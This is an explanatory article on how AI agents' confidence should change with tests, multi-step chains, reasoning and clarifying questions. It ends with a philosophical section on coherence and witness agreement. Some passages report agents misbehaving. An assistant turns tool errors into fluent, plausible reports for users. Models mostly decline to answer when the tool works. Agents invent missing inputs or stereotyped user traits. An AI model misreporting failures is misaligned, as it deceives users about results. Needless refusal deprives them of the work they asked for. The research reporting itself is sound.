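The 91% confidence after a passed test depends on the test rejecting most wrong programs. Suppose an agent misunderstands a bug and bases both the patch and the tests on that misunderstanding. If the tests pass 98% of correct programs but also 80% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Even if the tests run without errors, a pass then justifies raising confidence that the patch does what the user asked only from 50% to 55%.

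*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant in continuous use since March 2026, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. People discovered roughly 70% of its silent failures by looking at the output, while the tests and checks kept passing during most incidents. Passing every test was therefore poor evidence that the assistant was working. The tests may still have been useful, because any fault they caught early would never have become a silent failure. These figures come from a single system, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

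Agents also make mistakes when the tool works. In Dip and colleagues' tests without faults, the open models stated an average confidence of 1.00 but gave the right count in about 85% of runs. Since the catalogue was correct, the errors must have come from the agents, for example from a badly written query or a misread reply. Some of these runs may have ended without a number, so the true overconfidence could be smaller than 15 points.

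A correct result can also leave an agent with too little confidence. When prompted to check the counts themselves, the three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs. But with a working catalogue, their accuracy fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer. Dip and colleagues had no records of the runs, so they couldn't tell whether the models had misread the checks or become too cautious.

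In some incidents, the assistant's language model received an error and turned it into a fluent, plausible report for the user. Wu considers this misreading the most dangerous. The error should have lowered confidence in the result, but the user saw only the report.

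## How should confidence change over a chain of inferences?

An agent's confidence in a whole task should usually be lower than its confidence in any single step, because a mistake in any step can make the result wrong. Its confidence in the task should rise when a step passes a real check or new information settles a doubt. Further reasoning justifies higher confidence only if it could have exposed a mistake.

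### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a task succeeds only if all twenty of its steps are right, and each step has a 95% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If a check repairs four in five errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of success rises to $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. A check based on some of the agent's misunderstandings might repair only half the errors, which would make the chance of success 60%.

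An agent that knew these rates and had no check on its steps should start with 36% confidence. Once someone has verified the first ten steps, only the other ten could still be wrong, and its confidence should rise to 60%. If nobody has verified the first ten, completing them provides no evidence that they were right, and its confidence should stay at 36%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to work out how long a task can be. With step accuracy $p$, the chance of success falls to $s$ after

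$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 95% accuracy, the chance of success reaches 50% after about 14 steps. At 99%, it takes about 69, so a small gain in step accuracy allows a much longer task.

All this assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If they aren't, a chain of twenty steps that are each right 95% of the time can succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. The success rate is 95% if the only source of error is a misread request that ruins every step in 5% of tasks, and 0% if every task contains exactly one error, at a random step.

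Errors often cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If steps are right 99% of the time in the easy half of tasks and 91% in the hard half, the average is still 95%, but the agent completes 48% of 20-step tasks instead of the 36% predicted by multiplying the average across steps. Multiplying gives too optimistic an estimate when getting one step right makes another harder. For example, a travel assistant may book the comfortable flight the user wanted and then have too little money left for a suitable hotel.

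### The request, the actions and the observations

The sum that Oh and colleagues use for a trajectory's uncertainty also counts messages from the user and results from tools. The user makes a request $O_0$ under a task specification $E_0$. At each turn $i$, the agent takes an action $A_i$, which depends on the previous state $E_{i-1}$ and the latest observation $O_{i-1}$. The state consists of the record of the conversation and the contents of the database. A fixed rule updates it, so it adds no uncertainty of its own. The user or a tool then returns a new observation $O_i$. The total uncertainty over $T$ turns is

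$$U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\,\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the request, and the sum adds the uncertainty in each action and each observation. $U$ can be the entropy or, for a single trajectory, the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding negative logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. For twenty steps with a probability of 0.95 each, the negative logarithms add up to 1.03, and $e^{-1.03}$ is 0.36 again.

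Here, however, the probabilities measure how predictable an action or message was, and a predictable action can be wrong. A high uncertainty score can mean that the agent lacks knowledge or that several next steps would work, such as searching by price or by departure time. Oh and colleagues list telling these two cases apart as an open problem.

Another problem is that the total can never fall as the agent works, because no term in the sum can be negative, even though the agent's doubt about the task can fall. Suppose a user asks for a flight "on Thursday" and is equally likely to mean this week or next. An agent that always assumes this week adds almost nothing to the total and books the right day half the time. If it asks instead, the reply adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the total because the agent can't predict it. The reply is useful for the same reason, and it raises the agent's chance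 of booking the right day from 50% to nearly 100%.

The sum is therefore a poor guide to how confident the agent should be now. The agent should instead estimate the target Hathidara proposed, which is the probability of success given everything so far. This probability can rise or fall.

Average uncertainty over the steps can also fall, but that isn't necessarily a good sign. In the telecom tasks in Oh and colleagues' pilot, the average uncertainty of the agents' actions fell more sharply towards the end of failed conversations.

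### Four ways to combine step scores

Even when each step has a sensible confidence score, developers have to decide how to combine the scores. They can multiply them, average them, or use only the lowest or the last. The table applies each rule to three invented tasks in which the steps are independent and all must be right.

| Step confidences | Product | Weakest step | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
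| 60%, 95%, 95%, 99% | 54% | 60% | 87% | 99% |
| Four steps at 85% | 52% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Twenty steps at 95% | 36% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, only the product gives the true chance of success. The weakest step's probability is still a useful upper limit, because a task can't be more likely to succeed than its least certain necessary step, whether or not the steps are independent. The average doesn't account for the number of steps, so it is highest for the twenty-step task, even though that task is the most likely to fail.

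Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it understood a request for a ticket and 99% confident that it filled in the payment form correctly. The last score is the worst guide to whether it bought the right ticket, because it covers only the form. But if the last score is the agent's confidence in the whole task, given the full record, it already includes the earlier doubts, and combining it with the earlier scores would count them twice.

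Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, reports preliminary results comparing final token scores with average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The main measure was the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.69. The final token scores did far worse than that, with 4.37 on a set of mathematics problems and 5.72 on a set of causal reasoning problems, while the averages got 0.56 and 0.55. These were reasoning problems without tools, so the results don't show which rule would work best for an agent.

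For agents, Mao proposes a rule that carries confidence forward from step to step:

$$c_t=\delta\,c_t^{\text{raw}}+(1-\delta)\,\gamma\,c_{t-1}.$$

Here $c_t^{\text{raw}}$ is the score of the current step, $c_{t-1}$ is the confidence carried over from the previous step, and $\delta$ sets the balance between them. The factor $\gamma$ is the probability the agent assigned beforehand to the kind of tool result it received, such as a success or an error. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.4, the current score is 0.9 and the earlier confidence is 0.8. If the agent gave a search a 90% chance of succeeding and it succeeds, the agent's confidence is 0.79. If the search instead returns an error, which the agent gave a 10% chance, its confidence drops to 0.41.

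Lowering confidence after an unexpected error makes sense, but the rule lowers it after an unexpected success too. If the agent had given the search a 10% chance of success and it succeeded, confidence would also drop to 0.41. Like the average, the rule doesn't account for the length of the chain, so twenty steps at 95% with no surprises leave confidence at 95%. Other researchers train predictors on whole trajectories instead of fixing a rule in advance.

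### What longer reasoning does to confidence

An agent often reasons at length between tool calls without receiving new information. That reasoning can still justify a change in confidence. Adding up a column of figures again in a different order would expose many mistakes, so getting the same total is evidence that it is right, whereas merely repeating a guess is not evidence for the guess.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on more than 15,000 questions from 57 subjects. The models either answered directly or first reasoned through at least three steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the letter of its chosen option. Reasoning raised accuracy and also raised every model's average confidence. Confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

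The ECE rose for five of the seven models, including from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini. When Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, the ECE rose for all seven. So the two OpenAI models probably improved overall because reasoning corrected enough of their answers to offset their inflated confidence in the answers it left unchanged.

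A model can be more confident after reasoning than before, even when the reasoning doesn't support its answer. In one example, a model asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis reasoned that all four were symptoms. It then chose bradycardia, the right answer, with about 10 percentage points more confidence than when it had answered directly.

Like Damani and colleagues, Fu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself pushes up the option's probability. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested a more extreme version of this process on models that handle images and text. After each answer, the model had to reason further and answer again with all its earlier answers in view. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1, but accuracy had not improved. The experiment was small and artificial, but it isolates the effect of seeing an earlier answer.

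These results concern token probabilities, but Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked reasoning models to state their confidence. They varied the depth of reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The abstract says that the models became more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but accuracy and calibration both improved on average across five benchmarks.

The benchmarks explain much of the difference. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, accuracy barely rose and the ECE increased much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2. Since all of these answers were wrong, the ECE here is the model's average confidence, so extra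 reasoning did make both models more confident in their mistakes.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes an answer in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model, became more confident in a wrong date. It first wrote "maybe in 2005" and later "I am fairly sure it's 2005". With longer reasoning, wrong final answers also tended to appear earlier in the text and recur more often. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), larger reasoning budgets made models overconfident about climate science statements. That benchmark compares a model's confidence with the confidence experts assign to each statement, which is slightly different from measuring how often the model is right. Reasoning models still had the best results on it.

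However, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. Qwen3 was much better calibrated with its reasoning mode on than off. Ordinary models also became better calibrated, on two datasets and three measures, when the prompt included three examples of slow, careful reasoning.

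The difference between working out an answer and recalling a fact can't fully explain when reasoning helps and when it hurts. Mei and colleagues' results fit the idea that reasoning helps with the first and hurts with the second, but the three examples of careful reasoning came from a set of trivia questions. The studies also made different comparisons. Switching reasoning on may prompt a model to consider alternatives, while a larger reasoning budget may only give it more time to defend its first answer. Fu and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation neatly either, although they used small or older models and token probabilities instead of stated confidence.

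It is safest for an agent's developer to test the calibration of its confidence after long reasoning separately, preferably on the kind of question the agent will face. A separate review of the reasoning may also help. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws before stating its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more alike, so asking for several answers may not expose the overconfidence.

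### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described how one false statement by a language model can lead to others. Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in long tasks. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without step-by-step reasoning.

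Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. An agent that estimated its chance of success from its accuracy on the first few steps would therefore be badly overconfident.

To test whether past mistakes contributed, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the previous total was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they too got worse as errors increased.

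Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce likely continuations, since another error is a likely continuation of a record full of errors. Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of success if one error already ruins the task. When the agent could have recovered, though, the first mistake makes the steps needed to repair the damage less reliable. After discovering an error, an agent should therefore lower its confidence in its later steps as well as in the faulty one.

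Reasoning removed the effect in these tests. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. The researchers suggest that training rewarded these models for succeeding rather than for continuing the text, or that each turn was more independent because the models could no longer see their earlier reasoning. Removing earlier turns from the history helped models without reasoning, but telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not reliably do more than six, while the related reasoning model R1 did over 100.

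A single mistake can also persist while every later step looks right. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process up to 400 records and number each one. Without any tampering, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs. Serval then changed the number in one of the model's past answers to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs of this test, the model continued from the false number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later.

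Each of those later steps added one correctly, so Sinha and colleagues' measure would mark them all as right. If an agent's step scores reflected only how easy each addition was, the product, the average and the last score would all be close to 100%, but the count would still be wrong. Mao argues that tools can make this worse, because a confident but wrong action can return a misleading observation that makes the next step look more certain. For example, an assistant that searches for flights in the wrong week still gets a list that looks normal. Mao's argument is plausible but untested, and neither Sinha and colleagues nor Serval measured the models' confidence.

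Serval's results are also a reason not to use one accuracy figure for every kind of step. In the runs where the count stayed perfect, the model got worse at recognizing records it had seen before. The chance of a first error of this kind rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in every run, although the model's handling of the current record changed little.

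An outside check corrected the persistent error. When Serval put the true count before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. In another test with irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs had counting errors without this reminder and none had them with it. It is unclear whether a single reminder would be enough. Serval supplied the exact count, but a real agent would have to get it from a source other than its own last answer, such as a short program that counts the records.

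## How can an agent judge what the user wants, and when should it ask?

An agent can infer what a user wants from the request and from the user's past behaviour, but only the user can confirm it. The agent should ask when the user's answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption.

Doubt about what the user asked for is separate from doubt about how to do it. The travel assistant may be 99% sure that it can buy the cheapest seat to Lisbon, but only 70% sure that "nothing too expensive" means the cheapest seat. Its chance of buying the right ticket is then about 69%. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes that agents ask the user when they are unsure about the goal and use their tools when they are unsure about the state of the world.

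### Doing the wrong thing well

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured execution and understanding separately. It gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", an agent could find the restaurant in the user's activity history, but only a simulated user knew the time and the number of guests. Where possible, the hidden details differed from the app's default settings, so that guessing would rarely work.

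Claude Opus 5 did best. It met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out an operation, such as making a reservation, but got everything right on only 47.7% of tasks. It chose correctly for 76% of the details it could infer from the history and 51% of those only the user knew. It asked for 44% of these, while the other six agents asked for 11% to 26%. Yet 23% to 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary, because they repeated an earlier question or concerned something irrelevant or already in the history. Adding a separate clarification phase led agents to ask for more of the missing details and complete more tasks, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

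*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents similarly tended to make up a missing tool input instead of asking for it.

### Why success is a poor score for understanding

Scoring an agent's confidence requires knowing the right answer, and often only the user knows what they wanted. Sometimes the user doesn't know either. A person who asks for "a nice hotel" may discover what she wants only after seeing three, and until then there is no right answer against which to score an agent's 70% confidence.

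Benchmarks avoid this problem by fixing the answer in advance. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, Ning and colleagues edited the user's history to make the preference clear. The edits make the tasks easier to score but remove many of the cases in which an agent should be about 60% confident.

A correct result also doesn't prove that the agent understood the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 successful runs by four models on website tasks that called for a clarifying question. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose one, so it was guessing. The agent had received an answer that settled the choice in only three runs.

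An automatic score can also differ from the user's rating. In one case in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a user hiring someone wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped without sending it. The automatic check gave the run zero because the task was unfinished. The user, who still wanted to hire, gave it two out of five.

Calibration is easier to measure when users leave a record of their choices. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested whether two models could predict which Luxembourgish comments a user would like. Both were overconfident, and a simple statistical baseline beat them on accuracy and calibration. The model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 3 billion but worse calibrated. Training on the task substantially reduced the calibration error. However, predicting a like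 is a much narrower task than predicting what someone wants from a trip.

### Traits the user never mentioned

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) built MirageBench, a benchmark that measures how often models make unsupported claims about users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims from the responses into four groups: stated by the user, reasonably inferred in one step, based on a stereotype, or made up. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were based on a stereotype or made up. For example, models inferred that a user had a modern, functional apartment because the user was a software engineer. A human annotator also judged whether each of 400 claims was supported, and agreed with Claude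 Opus 4.7 on 95% of them.

When models described the user's home, 58% of their claims were unsupported, compared with 27% when they chose a present. Describing an unseen home from three facts about its owner requires invention, so the overall figure probably overstates how often models mistake guesses for knowledge. The judging model also counted assumptions implied by the task as unsupported, such as that a user who asks for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. Unsupported claims can still be true, so these percentages are not error rates. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what followed from the three facts, the judging model rated only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect.

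Asking a model to review its own claims helped somewhat. For nine of the 12 models, the reviews were fairly good at identifying that model's less well supported responses, with an AUROC of about 0.75 or higher. The other three scored only 0.58 to 0.65. But the reviews were misleading for comparing models. Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judging model labelled 49%. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 58% and 43%. Models that labelled fewer of their claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims, although with only 12 models this could be chance.

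An invented trait can also stop an agent from asking a necessary question. If the agent has assumed that the user is a student on a tight budget, "nothing too expensive" no longer seems ambiguous. Later evidence may not correct the assumption. In a pilot with two fictional users, GPT-5.5 stored "urban professional lifestyle" about one of them and kept it after the user described their first trip to a big city for fun. The prompt had told the models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them.

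### Separate scores for the request and the action

If an agent gives only one confidence score, a low score could mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev had agents give two scores at every step. The first was the agent's rating of how incomplete the request was, from 0 (everything was specified) through 0.5 (the user probably had an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details were missing). At 0.5 or above, the agent had to ask for clarification. The second was its confidence that its chosen action would help complete the task, given its current understanding of the goal.

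Matsnev compared this with two methods that used a single confidence score per step. One dropped the score after each step, and the other kept it in the agent's history with an explanation. Agents could ask for clarification under all three methods. The tests used 100 shopping tasks from WebShop and 100 household tasks from ALFWorld. Half of the tasks in each set left out something important, such as the colour of a shirt or where to put a mug. If an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version.

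The table averages the published results for five models. F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. A decision is correct if the agent asked about an incomplete request or didn't ask about a complete one.

| | One score, dropped | One score, kept | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, F1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Household tasks, correct decisions | 58% | 63% | 68% |
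| Shopping tasks, F1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Shopping tasks, correct decisions | 32% | 29% | 49% |

On household tasks, using two scores improved F1 by 73% over the first method and 36% over the second. These figures overstate the improvement, because an agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67 while deciding correctly only half the time. The two-score method decided correctly more often than that on household tasks, but on shopping tasks it was no better than chance on average. Its shopping results ranged from 72% correct decisions with GLM-4.7 to 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

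Models use the scale for rating requests differently, and their ratings are not probabilities. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 on household tasks rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07.

Separating the scores didn't eliminate the overconfidence, which appeared with all three methods. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Some of the overconfidence may come from the wording, because the agent stated its confidence that an action would help assuming it had understood the goal, but the evaluation compared that number with success on the whole task.

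The extra instructions also seem to have distracted the agents. Average success across five benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two scores. In runs where only the simplest method succeeded, the agent with two scores had often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that a correct action is worth 10 points to the user, a wrong one costs 20, and asking costs 1 and always resolves the doubt. If the agent has a probability $p$ of being right, acting at once is worth

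$$10p-20(1-p)=30p-20.$$

Asking first is always worth $10-1=9$.

| Chance of being right | Value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 97% | 9.1 | 9 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9 |

Acting is better only when $30p-20>9$, which means above about 97%. More generally, if a correct action gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$ and a question costs $k$, the agent should act only when

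$$p>1-\frac{k}{G+L}.$$

If the user could cancel a wrong ticket with a loss of 2 points, the threshold would fall to about 92%. With the original stakes, if the user were in a meeting and an interruption took away 6 points, the threshold would be 80%. So no single level of confidence is right for every action.

Suppose the agent estimates a 98% chance of being right when the true rate is 80%. It expects 9.4 points from acting, so it doesn't ask. Acting actually earns 4 points on average, while asking would have earned 9. If the agent instead estimates 80% when the true rate is 98%, it asks unnecessarily and gets 9 points instead of 9.4. With these stakes, overconfidence loses more than twelve times as many points as equally large underconfidence.

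Correcting the first agent's confidence scores would be enough to fix its decision, even if it still couldn't tell its good guesses from its bad ones. It would report 80% confidence every time, ask every time and get 9 points. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), fitting a model's stated confidence to past outcomes reduced the calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03 on factual questions, where the agent had to decide whether to look something up. Doing the same for intent would require a record of what earlier users actually wanted.

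Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to more than two possibilities and to questions that only partly resolve the doubt. The agent gives each thing $\theta$ that the user might want a probability $b(\theta)$. If $U(\theta,a)$ is the value of action $a$ when the user wants $\theta$, the value of acting now is

$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

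For a question $q$, the agent estimates how likely each answer $y$ is and what it would believe after hearing it, $b_y$. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

The agent asks a question when its value exceeds the penalty for asking. At 70% confidence in the example above, the question is worth $10-1=9$ and the penalty is 1. A question is worth nothing if the answer can't change what the agent does, even if the agent learns a lot about the user.

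Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. In one of the exceptions, a guessing task with a high penalty for asking questions, Gemini averaged −0.96 points, but it would have scored 0 by asking nothing. If its probabilities had been calibrated, the method should on average have done at least as well as acting without asking. Gemini probably overestimated how informative the answers would be.

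### Asking too often

Some questions annoy users more than others, so a fixed penalty per question is a simplification. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adds to the penalty when a question is hard to read or not worth asking, such as one asking users to confirm their only order. Two annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher calculated penalty more tiring 75% of the time. Question length made little difference.

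The researchers then limited how many questions agents could ask, testing eight models in four customer-service domains. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task reward lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

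The paper emphasizes that agents kept 86% to 94% of their reward, but they would have earned much of it without asking anything. The last column gives a better idea of how much the limits hurt the agents' performance.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how much it learns from them. In the telecom domain, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Having agents check each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests that models fall back on safe, generic questions unless they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty.

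An agent can ask too many questions and still miss the important ones. In the shopping tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents with no limit on questions obtained only 31% of the requirements the simulated user held back. Making an agent ask more may not help either. When *PersonaCUABench* required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task, its runs became longer without a clear gain in completed tasks.

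### What simulated users leave out

In most of these experiments, a language model or a fixed script played the user. These simulated users usually have a definite answer and give it when asked. In Matsnev's tests, any request for clarification, however vague, revealed the complete task. A real user might misunderstand a vague question or not know the answer.

Results can reverse depending on how much information the simulated user volunteers. When GPT-6 Astra was limited to one question, the check against earlier answers raised reward by 11.7 points with users who revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions for users. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of user is more realistic.

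*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

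*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares 31 simulators with 451 people, also reports that the simulators gave more uniformly positive feedback and that more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. Developers who rely on such feedback may underestimate how much a question bothers people. In the worked example, if the burden of a question on the user is really 3 points instead of 1, the agent should act without asking once it is 90% confident, rather than 97%.

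## Why can a coherent set of beliefs be false?

An agent that can't ask its user or check the world can still compare its beliefs with one another. They may agree because they are all true, or because the agent derived them all from the same mistake, in which case the set is coherent but false.

Coherence here means that beliefs support one another, so that each is more probable if the others are true. This requires more than obeying the rules of probability, since unrelated guesses can obey them too.

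### Lewis's witnesses and BonJour's system of beliefs

Philosophers who study knowledge came to this question through a regress. If every belief needs a reason and every reason is another belief, the reasons never end. Foundationalists stop the regress at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists say a system of beliefs is justified by how well the beliefs fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives two standard objections to coherentism. A system could fit together perfectly without any contact with reality, and for any coherent system there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it.

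In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave what is still the best argument that coherence can lead to truth. He imagined fairly unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but witnesses could tell so many different false stories that several would rarely choose the same one by chance.

A numerical example shows how strong this argument is. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit only 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he did it rises from 10% to 30%. If three name him, the probability is 86%, and if five do, it is 99%, even though each witness is wrong more often than right.

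Lewis thought that memories can support each other as witnesses' reports do. A vague recollection from the age of five deserves little trust, but many such recollections that fit together can become highly probable. He held that agreement is worthless if the witnesses "fudged their stories into agreement" (quoted in Olsson 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*). Agreement also doesn't help unless each report has some credibility of its own.

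In 1985, Laurence BonJour accepted that agreement between reports counts as evidence only if the reports are independent, but he denied that each report needs some credibility of its own. He argued that even if all the witnesses are known liars, enough agreement between independent reports leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation. He applied this to beliefs that come to us without inference, such as that there is a cup on the table. If such beliefs keep arriving independently and fitting together, we have reason to trust them, even if we had none at the start. This is also his answer to the objection about contact with reality, since a made-up system would probably soon clash with beliefs from observation.

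### When agreement is evidence

Take a claim $A$ with a prior probability of 10%. Each witness asserts it 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Let $E_i$ be the report of witness $i$. If the witnesses are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one likelihood ratio per report:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid A)}{P(E_i\mid \neg A)}.$$

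The prior odds are 1 to 9, and each report has a likelihood ratio of $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.33. Five reports multiply the odds by $2.33^5$, or about 69, giving odds of 7.7 to 1 and a probability of 88%.

Now suppose the other four witnesses repeat whatever the first one says. Once the first has spoken, their reports will be the same whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the first report affects the probability, which is 21%. The last column of the table covers independent witnesses who assert the claim equally often whether it is true or false.

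| Witnesses who agree | Independent and informative | All repeating the first | Independent but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| 2 | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| 3 | 59% | 21% | 10% |
| 5 | 88% | 21% | 10% |

Someone who saw only the five matching statements could not tell which column applied. Agreement is evidence only if the sources are independent and each has some credibility.

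Independence here has a precise meaning. Once we fix whether the claim is true, one report must tell us nothing further about another:

$$P(E_2\mid E_1,A)=P(E_2\mid A),\qquad P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)=P(E_2\mid\neg A).$$

Good witnesses tend to agree because they are responding to the same facts. Olsson stresses that this kind of correlation is harmless. Correlation is harmful when witnesses tend to make the same mistake, which can happen without any copying, for example if two witnesses who never met read the same false newspaper report.

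Sources can also be partly independent. If each of the four later witnesses has a 50% chance of repeating the first and otherwise reports honestly, their agreement raises the probability to 43%. Their agreement is still evidence, but it is much weaker than if they were fully independent.

The last column of the table shows that Lewis was right about credibility, at least on the usual definitions. If each report alone leaves the probability unchanged, every likelihood ratio is 1, and so is their product. Michael Huemer published a version of this proof in 1997, and Olsson later generalized it.

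BonJour's view seems plausible because a witness who usually lies can still provide evidence. With ten suspects, a witness who names the culprit only 20% of the time names each innocent suspect about 9% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If five such witnesses independently named Smith, the probability of his guilt would rise to 86%. A witness has no credibility only if they are right 10% of the time, the same rate as blind guessing.

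Roche defends BonJour along similar lines. He thinks coherentists should only have to show that coherence works when we are ignorant of our own reliability, that is, when we are as likely to be reliable as unreliable. If a witness to Roche's crime is equally likely to always tell the truth or always lie, one accusation raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, and a matching accusation from a second such witness raises it to 90%. On this reading, much of the dispute is about what "no credibility" means. Huemer came to doubt his own proof, mainly because he now prefers other definitions of independence and "no credibility". BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism.

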